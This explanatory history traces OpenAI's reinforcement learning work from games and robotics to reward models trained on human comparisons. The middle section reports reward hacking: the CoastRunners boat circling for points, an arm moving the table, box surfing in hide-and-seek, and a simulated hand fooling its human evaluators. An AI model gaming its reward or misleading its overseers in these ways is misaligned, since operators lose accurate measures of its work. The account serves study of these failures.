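# From game and robotics reinforcement learning to PPO for human feedback at OpenAI

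## Reinforcement learning and OpenAI's first goals, 2015 to 2016

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high score. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, spent its first years applying it to simulated robots and video games. In 2017 its researchers published an algorithm for that work, proximal policy optimization (PPO). By 2022 the company was using PPO to train chatbots, even though conversations, unlike games, have no built-in score.

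### How an agent learns from reward

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and whatever it acts on (a game, a simulated arm, a web page) is its environment. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. An episode is one complete run, from a randomly drawn starting state to an end state. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward per episode, in as few episodes as possible. The agent chooses each action by a rule called the policy, which in modern work is a neural network. The reward function is the formula or program that computes the reward.

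Take a game with two buttons. Left pays 1 point, right pays 3, and the episode ends after one press. The agent does not know the payoffs. Its policy has a single adjustable number, θ, which sets the probability p of pressing right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the agent presses each button half the time and earns 2 points on average. Suppose it also estimates that it will earn 2 points. The advantage of an action is the points it earns minus that estimate, so right has an advantage of +1 and left has an advantage of −1.

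A policy gradient method makes actions more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. After each press it changes θ by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · A · d(log π(a))/dθ

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, A is the advantage and α is a step size, which we can set to 1. The derivative gives the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. It equals 1 − p = 0.5 for right and −p = −0.5 for left. So θ moves by 1 × 0.5 = +0.5 if the agent pressed right, and by (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5 if it pressed left. Either way, the probability of pressing right rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and the average score rises from 2 to about 2.24. Further presses push that probability toward 1.

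The subtraction makes the updates steadier. With the raw reward in place of the advantage, a press of the left button would move θ by 1 × (−0.5), toward the worse button, because the reward is positive. A press of the right button would move it by +1.5. Both versions average +0.5 over many presses, but the raw version's updates vary more, so it needs many more trials to settle. In longer games the same rule applies at every step, and the advantage covers all the reward that follows the action. The estimates are noisier in these games, and one oversized update can ruin a decent policy. PPO and its 2015 predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), were designed to keep the updates small.

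The rule uses the reward only as a number, so the arithmetic is the same whether a game program, a physics simulator or a person produced it. That is a large part of how an algorithm from games could be applied to text. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked on the podcast TalkRL, "where does the reward function come from?" Programmers write it for a benchmark, but in real use, Schulman said, people have to look at what the system did and decide whether it was good. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had made a related point in a 2018 talk, transcribed by Hart (2018) in *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*. He said that in the formal framework the environment gives the agent its rewards, whereas in the real world the agent has to work them out from what it observes.

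### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, engineers run it over a very large body of text and adjust it, token by token, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described an early OpenAI model that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews.

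That network is already a policy, as in the two-button game. The text so far is the observation, each possible token is a button, and one finished answer is an episode, but there is no reward yet. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way its training text would. Schulman complained on TalkRL that such models are just "trying to imitate the training corpus", whether or not that helps the person asking.

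Schulman described two ways to divide text into actions when discussing WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. Its training treated the browsing and writing as one long episode, in which every command and word was made of tokens. When the task is only to pick the best of several finished answers, each whole answer can count as a single action. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, a problem with one situation, one choice and one reward. It is like the two-button game, but with a question to answer and a vast number of possible choices.

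Reinforcement learning for language differs from that for games mainly in its starting point. A game-playing agent in 2016 normally began with random settings and found its first rewards by luck. An agent choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce any given ten-token sentence about once in 10^47 tries, so there would be nothing to reward. Pretraining removes that obstacle, but OpenAI had no pretrained model good enough in 2016.

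### What OpenAI set out to do

On December 11, 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without any need for financial return (OpenAI, 2015). It reported $1 billion in commitments from its funders. The announcement praised deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, but did not commit the company to a particular problem. Sutskever came from Google and was research director. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Schulman, another founder, was still finishing a doctorate at Berkeley. Wojciech Zaremba, also a founder, had spent a year each at Facebook AI Research and Google Brain and, according to an O'Reilly conference biography, went on to lead OpenAI's robotics team.

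In private emails that became public through Elon Musk's later lawsuit, OpenAI's founders dwell on competition with Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, whose programs had learned to play Atari games from the screen. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, who would co-chair OpenAI with Musk, writes in May 2015 that if AI is coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that OpenAI must get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind." A month later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players, and Metz (2016), in *Inside OpenAI*, named reinforcement learning as one of the key technologies behind it. DeepMind's results gave competing laboratories a reason to work on games.

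OpenAI's interest in robotics came from the people who joined it. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that early work in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory there included getting a two-armed robot to tie knots. Each demonstration took so much special engineering that Schulman doubted the methods would ever do anything sophisticated in the real world. Meanwhile, deep learning had produced robust vision systems from large amounts of data. Schulman wondered how to apply it to robotics, and "the conclusion I came to was reinforcement learning." Abbeel and Sergey Levine, who had both written the TRPO paper with Schulman and others, became advisers to OpenAI.

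Language, by contrast, looked unpromising. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman recalls being struck by Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments. He then asked professors at Harvard about AI research and found language processing full of hand-coded parse trees. In a February 2016 email published by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever wrote, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now," where "we" could mean the laboratory or the whole field. He also thought that AI lacked key ideas, and that massive computer clusters, though worth having, mattered less than people who might supply those ideas. On that view, a simulated game is a good place to work because trials are easy to run and the score is unambiguous.

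On June 20, 2016, Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk published a list of technical goals. OpenAI (2016) named four:

1. Build a metric of progress: how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks.
2. Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework.
3. Build an agent that can carry out a complex task specified in language, and ask for clarification when the task is ambiguous.
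4. Train a single agent able to solve any game in the initial metric.

OpenAI called robotics "a good testbed for many challenges in AI" and games "virtual mini-worlds", and said DeepMind's game results had inspired it. So robotics and games were both means to general learning algorithms from the start.

The third goal shows that OpenAI's leaders were already interested in language in 2016, although the usual account is that OpenAI worked on games first and discovered language later. They wanted a system that could hold a conversation and follow complex instructions, which is close to a description of InstructGPT, the model OpenAI would train with PPO in 2022. They wrote that promising algorithms existed for translation, parsing and question answering but not for these more advanced aims, and they expected to have to invent new ones.

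The first goal refers to the user's intended goal, but an agent is trained only on the output of its reward function. It can therefore earn a high reward without doing what the user intended, as happened later that year in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners.

### Gym, Universe and the web browser

The metric was to run on Gym, a free software toolkit that OpenAI had released that spring. Schulman, Brockman and Zaremba were among the people who wrote it. Before Gym, researchers had several separate collections of test problems, such as one for Atari games and another for simulated robots. Gym put many such problems behind one interface with two main commands. The "reset" command starts an episode and returns an observation. The "step" command takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the episode. The initial collection had small textbook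 control problems, arithmetic on sequences of digits, Atari games, Go on two board sizes and robots in a physics simulator.

OpenAI Gym standardized only the environment and left the design of the agent to the researcher. An algorithm written for its interface could therefore be moved from a simulated robot to an Atari game with little new code, which made it natural to look for a single algorithm that did well on everything. Each environment had a version number, so that CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1 if anything in it changed and old scores would not mix with new ones. OpenAI also asked entrants to the public scoreboards to write up their methods and link to their code, because reinforcement learning has no hidden test set and readers need some way to judge whether an algorithm merely fits the problems it was tuned on.

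Gym's developers also wanted users to report how quickly an algorithm learned, as well as how well it finally played. They reasoned that anyone could raise the final score by using more computation, so comparing only final scores would measure computing budgets rather than algorithms. The common interface survives in Gym's successor, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) present in *Gymnasium*. They still count the lack of standard environments and implementations among the obstacles to progress in the field.

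In Gym, a programmer had to connect each game to the interface. OpenAI released Universe in December 2016 to try to avoid that work. According to its documentation, *Universe* ran an ordinary program inside a sealed container and gave the agent the same interface a person would have, with screen pixels as input and keyboard and mouse events as output. The target rate was 60 frames a second, and the program did not wait for the agent to compute. Brockman told Stratechery that as early as November 2015 the founders envisioned an AI trained end to end on pixels, keyboard and mouse that could take on any task people do at a computer. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could then be applied to "robotics, natural language processing, and whatever else." In *Issue 19* of a newsletter, Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI,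 suggested that competition in AI was shifting from static datasets to environments and computation.

Universe's first release had more than 1,000 environments, but only a few hundred of them came with a reward signal. Connecting a program to an agent had become easy, but defining success was still hard. In a passage quoted in bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*, OpenAI's staff wrote that agents carry no experience over to new tasks, so researchers start them from scratch and let them "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". They proposed training agents on a wide range of games and applications to build up their knowledge of the world. Language models later got much of that knowledge from text. TeamDay's *John Schulman* lists Universe among early projects that Schulman now regards as right but premature.

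Some of the Universe environments were web pages. They came from a project called World of Bits, in which agents had to complete tasks on the internet through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. The web has no score, and it changes from day to day, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) dealt with both problems in *World of Bits*. They paid crowdworkers to pose tasks as questions in plain language and demonstrate the answers on real sites, while software saved the web traffic so that agents could practice on a frozen copy. They trained agents to imitate the demonstrations and also used reinforcement learning. The agents completed a range of the tasks but performed far worse than people.

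Schulman told TalkRL that the project was "way too early." An agent given a task such as finding a building's address had to learn to read the screen, understand the request and use the browser, all from pixels. OpenAI dropped the idea for some years and returned to it with WebGPT, which read the text of web pages and started from a pretrained model. Casey Chu, who worked on the 2025 ChatGPT agent, said its computer-use part had the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Chu guessed that training now used something like 100,000 times as much computation. His colleague Issa Fulford said that a model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning is worth applying, which the agents of 2016 could not do.

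None of this turned OpenAI toward language at the time. In June 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk the first of a series of progress updates, which OpenAI has since published. Its headings were compute, the video game Dota 2, rapid learning of new games, robotics, and self-play, in which agents improve by competing against one another. The update mentioned language only once, as something that simulated agents might develop among themselves. Sutskever had completely changed his view of hardware, and wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he predicted that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and there should be "convincing chatbots". He still expected the algorithm for general intelligence to come from experiments in a competitive simulation.

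## Agents that exploited games and simulators, 2016 to 2019

By December 2016, OpenAI's researchers were running experiments on racing games using Universe, their software for connecting agents to ordinary programs. One of the games was CoastRunners, in which boats race around a course. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly and, if possible, first. But they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course.

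OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to play the boat racing game CoastRunners. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems on racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was still about 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

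The boat earned an excellent score on the benchmark, so someone had to watch it to see that anything was wrong. A reward exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behavior that scores well under the reward function but doesn't do what the designers wanted.

### Why circling beats finishing

A made-up race illustrates the logic. Each run lasts 100 seconds, and the course has 25 evenly spaced targets worth 100 points each. A good player hits them all and finishes just as time runs out, scoring 2,500 points. The lagoon is 20 seconds from the start, and each lap of it takes 10 seconds and hits three targets, for 300 points.

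A boat that reaches the lagoon has 500 points, with 80 seconds left. If it races on to the finish, it earns another 2,000 points, for a total of 2,500. If it circles instead, it never finishes but earns 8 × 300 = 2,400 points, for a total of 2,900.

A policy gradient method pushes the agent toward the lagoon. Suppose that at first the agent races on half the time and circles half the time. Suppose also that it correctly estimates it will earn 2,200 points on average from that point. Circling then has an advantage of +200 and racing on has an advantage of −200, so a correctly working algorithm makes circling more likely with each update.

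An obvious fix is to add a bonus for crossing the line, which in this example would have to exceed 400 points. But the minimum bonus depends on details unrelated to racing, such as the length of a run. If runs last 200 seconds and crossing the line ends the run, circling earns 500 + 18 × 300 = 5,900 points, and the bonus has to exceed 3,400. A designer who tested a bonus of 1,000 on short runs would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

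*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest case, the agent earns only the change in some quantity that depends on its position, such as distance covered along the course. It gains points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back, so a full circle earns zero. The CoastRunners targets lacked this property because they reappeared after the boat hit them. The score came with the game rather than from OpenAI, and the game's human players already knew that they were in a race.

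Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argue that a poor algorithm may end up closer to the intended behavior than a good one, because it may never find an intricate loophole. Designers therefore have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improve.

### What "Concrete Problems" had already described

Six months earlier, in June 2016, Amodei had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper listed five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior from badly designed machine learning systems. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were then at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano was at UC Berkeley, and only John Schulman was at OpenAI. Amodei had joined Schulman there by the time of the CoastRunners post, and Christiano started full-time in 2017.

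"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the designers reward the robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase in its way, because nobody thought to penalize that. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. In both cases the designers have specified the wrong objective. A separate problem, called scalable oversight, arises when the designers could recognize good work but cannot practically check it often enough. The remaining two problems concern dangerous actions a robot might try while learning and conditions that differ from those it was trained in.

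Amodei and colleagues argued that mistakes in reward functions have general causes. A robot's sensors show it only part of the office, so its reward has to be based on incomplete information. More complicated programs have more bugs for an agent to find. A measure that normally tracks the goal can also stop tracking it when an agent optimizes the measure hard. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair sign of how much it cleans, but if the designers reward bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is Goodhart's law, and CoastRunners fits it well, since hitting more targets plausibly goes with racing better among people who are trying to win.

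The paper also noted that agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. The boat's failure was of a familiar kind. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes one from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for staying upright and for making progress toward a goal, but did not penalize it for riding away from it, so the cyclist learned to ride in circles.

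### From faulty rewards to human judgment

Clark and Amodei proposed three remedies besides writing reward functions more carefully. Researchers could train the agent to imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. They could have people evaluate the agent's episodes or share control with it, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Researchers could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which would favor finishing because racing games usually reward it.

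They warned that these methods might also have shortcomings, and used the last one as an example. An agent that had seen many games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly treat doing so as minor in a setting where the stakes were high. A neural network that inferred the reward might also assign high values to situations that don't correspond to any sensible goal.

That second weakness also affects human feedback once a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to predict a score, replaces the people. Clark and Amodei did not discuss mistakes in the human judgments themselves, but within a year a simulated hand at OpenAI had fooled its human evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object.

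The case for human judgment is that it is often easier to tell whether someone has done a task than to write down what the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block upside down. A better formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions, but a person can see that an upside-down block on the table isn't stacked without having to list them.

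People are slow, however, and agents can need millions of episodes. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a way around this half a year before the boat example, in their discussion of oversight. The agent would see its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, and a model trained on those would predict the reward for the rest. The agent might also request the reward where knowing it would help most. They proposed starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, and giving the reward on a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari games and later to a task with a more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion. If learning needed little enough data by then, they wrote, the rewards "could be provided directly by a human."

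Demonstrations, the first of the three remedies, did not always prevent exploits when agents were still trained to maximize the score. In 2018 Salimans and Chen of OpenAI used a single demonstration to help train an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent learned to make a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, although the game's makers may have intended the key to reappear.

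### The robot arm that moved the table

In early 2018 OpenAI added a set of simulated robot tasks to Gym. In one, FetchPush, an arm has to slide a block to a target position on a table. Later that year a user named Chopra reported on GitHub that an arm had reached the goal by moving the table. The case is now a standard entry in lists of exploits.

The reward function explains why this counted as success. By default, OpenAI gave the agent a reward of −1 until it achieved the goal, within some tolerance, and 0 once it had. According to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the tasks, the goal in the push task consists only of three coordinates for the block's final position. If the arm shoves the table 10 centimeters to the left and the block moves with it, the block's coordinates change just as they would if the arm had pushed the block that far.

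The training method may have helped the agent find this exploit. The arm had learned through hindsight experience replay, a technique for tasks in which success is rare at first. After a failed attempt, the program treats the place where the block ended up as the goal, so the attempt becomes a successful example of moving the block there. If the arm accidentally bumped the table and moved the block, that would become a successful example too.

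The CoastRunners score gave points for intermediate steps, and the agent kept collecting them forever. The push task, by default, rewarded only the final result. OpenAI encouraged researchers to use such rewards because it considered them more realistic for robotics. But even a reward for the final result leaves things out, and this one omitted the condition that the table should stay where it is.

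### Hide-and-seek in a faulty world

The best-known exploits by OpenAI's agents came in September 2019. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. They used PPO and, according to OpenAI's announcement, the same training infrastructure as for its Dota 2 agents and robot hand. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no separate reward for using boxes or ramps. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, no agent received any reward and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

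The agents learned to use the boxes and ramps anyway, because each team's new strategy created a problem for the other. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from locked boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were dragging ramps to the shelters and jumping in. After 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena first and lock them there.

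Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box before building the shelter.

Box surfing depended on an error in how the agents moved. The agents were spheres without feet, and the simulator moved them by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent holding the box beneath it therefore moved the box too. A person standing on a crate cannot drag it this way, because their feet push the crate backward as hard as their hands pull it forward.

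*Specification Gaming Examples* reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of three more exploits:

- **Endless running:** In rare cases hiders took a box and kept running with it, out of the arena and away from the seekers. This happened when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The published version deducts 10 points for going too far outside a square 18 meters across.
- **Removing the ramps:** Hiders exploited the contact physics, the simulator's calculation of what happens when objects touch, to get ramps out of the play area altogether.
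- **Launching:** Seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they were thrown upward.

Box surfing less clearly goes against what the designers wanted than the boat's behavior does. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and they did. The flaw was in the simulated world rather than the reward function. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages in the growth of the agents' skill, but near the end of the paper they list it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent.

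A behavior can surprise researchers without being an exploit. In another version of hide-and-seek, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped to see a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. This completely surprised the researchers, but it broke no law of physics, and they welcomed it as further evidence that competition produces complex behavior.

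Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, even though it has no such bugs, because the underlying fault is an assumption that the designers never examined. The designers of a traffic-routing system, for example, might assume without thinking about it that the road network's software has no security holes. Testing may not reveal the error in time. Box surfing took more than three times as many episodes to appear as ramp locking, so it would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

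### Did the exploits lead to the human-feedback work?

These exploits probably did not by themselves lead OpenAI to use human feedback, and most came too late to have motivated it. OpenAI's first paper on learning from human judgments appeared in 2017, before the table and the hide-and-seek paper. Its first paper on applying the method to language models came out in September 2019, the same month as the hide-and-seek paper, so the hide-and-seek results cannot have motivated that work either. Baker and colleagues responded to their own agents' exploits by calling for research into better environments and citing *Concrete Problems*; they did not recommend human feedback as the cure.

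Clark and Amodei presented CoastRunners as a reason to explore human feedback, but the idea was older. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which researchers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a policy to score well on it. When he published his first post on the topic in 2015, he already believed that the simplest plausible way to get AI systems to do what people want was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to produce highly rated actions.

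He also expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate. The more elaborate methods that interested him all involved learning from expensive human evaluations, and most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even the basic version of that was impractical. He wanted to show that the basic version worked so that others would take up the harder problems. He doesn't give exploits in games as a reason for the work.

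This account is one person's recollection, written years later in response to critics who thought the work had done more harm than good. *Concrete Problems* also used known exploits as evidence that the danger was general, so theory and exploits were never fully separate. CoastRunners may have mattered more to Amodei, who became Christiano's manager at OpenAI. Christiano had considered starting with synthetic feedback, generated by a program, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei convinced him that going straight to human judgments would be more compelling.

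## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017 to 2018

Christiano's project on human judgments produced results within half a year. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to a score. Instead, a person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and picked the better one. Safety researchers at OpenAI (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown) and DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) did the work together.

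To save human time, people judged only a small part of the agent's behavior, and a reward model scored the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested a similar approach a year earlier.

### Earlier work on learning from preferences

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later. An earlier system, TAMER (2009), learned from numerical ratings that a person gave while watching the agent act.

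Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour's group in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. The earlier experiments were much smaller. Akrour's group studied control problems with four independent ways to move (degrees of freedom) and small problems with a limited set of states. The group could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. Wilson's group used only simulated feedback.

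The 2017 experiments included robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games that the agent saw as pixels, so neural networks had to learn both the policy and the reward. The researchers asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour's group had used whole episodes. With short clips, the researchers collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than 10 times as much human time.

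### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software selects pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Another program trains the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

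As the agent improves, its clips show new behavior, and the person's answers about them update the reward model it trains on. The agent does not wait for these answers, so it can gather many hours of simulated experience while someone answers a few hundred questions.

Clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average. With very short clips, people needed time to understand what was happening. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

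### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model outputs a number for each step of behavior. Let R₁ be the sum of its outputs over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Equal totals give 50 percent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

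As the gap between the totals grows, the formula's probability P that the person prefers the first clip approaches 0 or 1, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers would favor the first clip, so the corrected probability is 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, it falls from 73 to about 71 percent.

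Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second. For a tie, it is the average, 0.79. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models extended this loss from two options to four.

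Training lowers the loss by raising the total for clips that people chose and lowering it for clips they rejected. Because each total is a sum over steps, the network learns a reward for every step, although people judged only whole clips. The error correction limits how much a single mistake can add to the loss. If the model's totals differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower total, the loss is about 3 with the correction and 10 without it.

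If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. The researchers rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before giving them to the agent.

The researchers also trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. To choose which pairs to show people, the software drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. The researchers called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

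### Do people judge clips by adding up rewards?

The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it, regardless of what is likely to happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They compare a clip of a car speeding toward a brick wall, ending before it hits, with one of a car that avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape gives the second clip a lower total reward, but most people would probably prefer it. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the agent's choices fall short of the best possible ones. When people judged clips from a simple grid-based task, this model predicted their preferences better than total reward did, though it assumes that people can recognize good play.

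Christiano and colleagues told contractors to base their decisions only on events they saw in the clip. This would have pushed the contractors toward judging the way the formula assumes.

The objection matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the episode, and the environment responds without randomness. Two finished answers to the same question meet those conditions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of the standard reward model for language. Still, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) found it unclear why a model developed for competitive games should work for language models, since people compare each answer with very few others.

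### TRPO and A2C, not PPO

Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with TRPO and used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari. OpenAI did not publish PPO, TRPO's successor, until the following month. A2C is a policy gradient method that gathers experience from several copies of a game at once. It trains a network to estimate the expected reward and uses those estimates to calculate advantages.

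"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) said that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task could be trained on the reward model's output. It preferred policy gradient methods because the reward function keeps changing during training, and these methods had already worked on such problems. The only usual setting it changed was TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Without enough randomness, an agent might explore too little after the reward changed.

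In August 2017, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the method. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, it came with three learning algorithms, including the PPO implementation from Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of reinforcement learning code. Researchers could therefore train a PPO agent on human comparisons two years before OpenAI published its first paper on training a language model this way.

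### Results on robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. They also removed indirect clues by covering the score on the Atari screen and letting episodes continue after a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling mattered. For comparison, they trained other agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

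On eight simulated robot tasks from Gym, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit for behavior that usually comes before a true reward.

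Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In most games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car, which an agent trying random actions rarely manages to do.

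The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* is more positive about Breakout, reporting scores of 20 to 50 with synthetic answers. The human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

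The method was meant to teach behavior for which nobody had a reward function. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended partly on the robot's height. It produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

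Another robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers made the comparisons for all three behaviors themselves, whereas contractors had made those for the standard tasks by following written criteria. For Hopper, the contractors were told to prefer movement to the right and use height to break ties. The standard-task experiments therefore showed that people could convey a goal through comparisons, but the researchers still had to put that goal into words.

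### What the comparisons cost

People saw very little of what the agents did. In Atari, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

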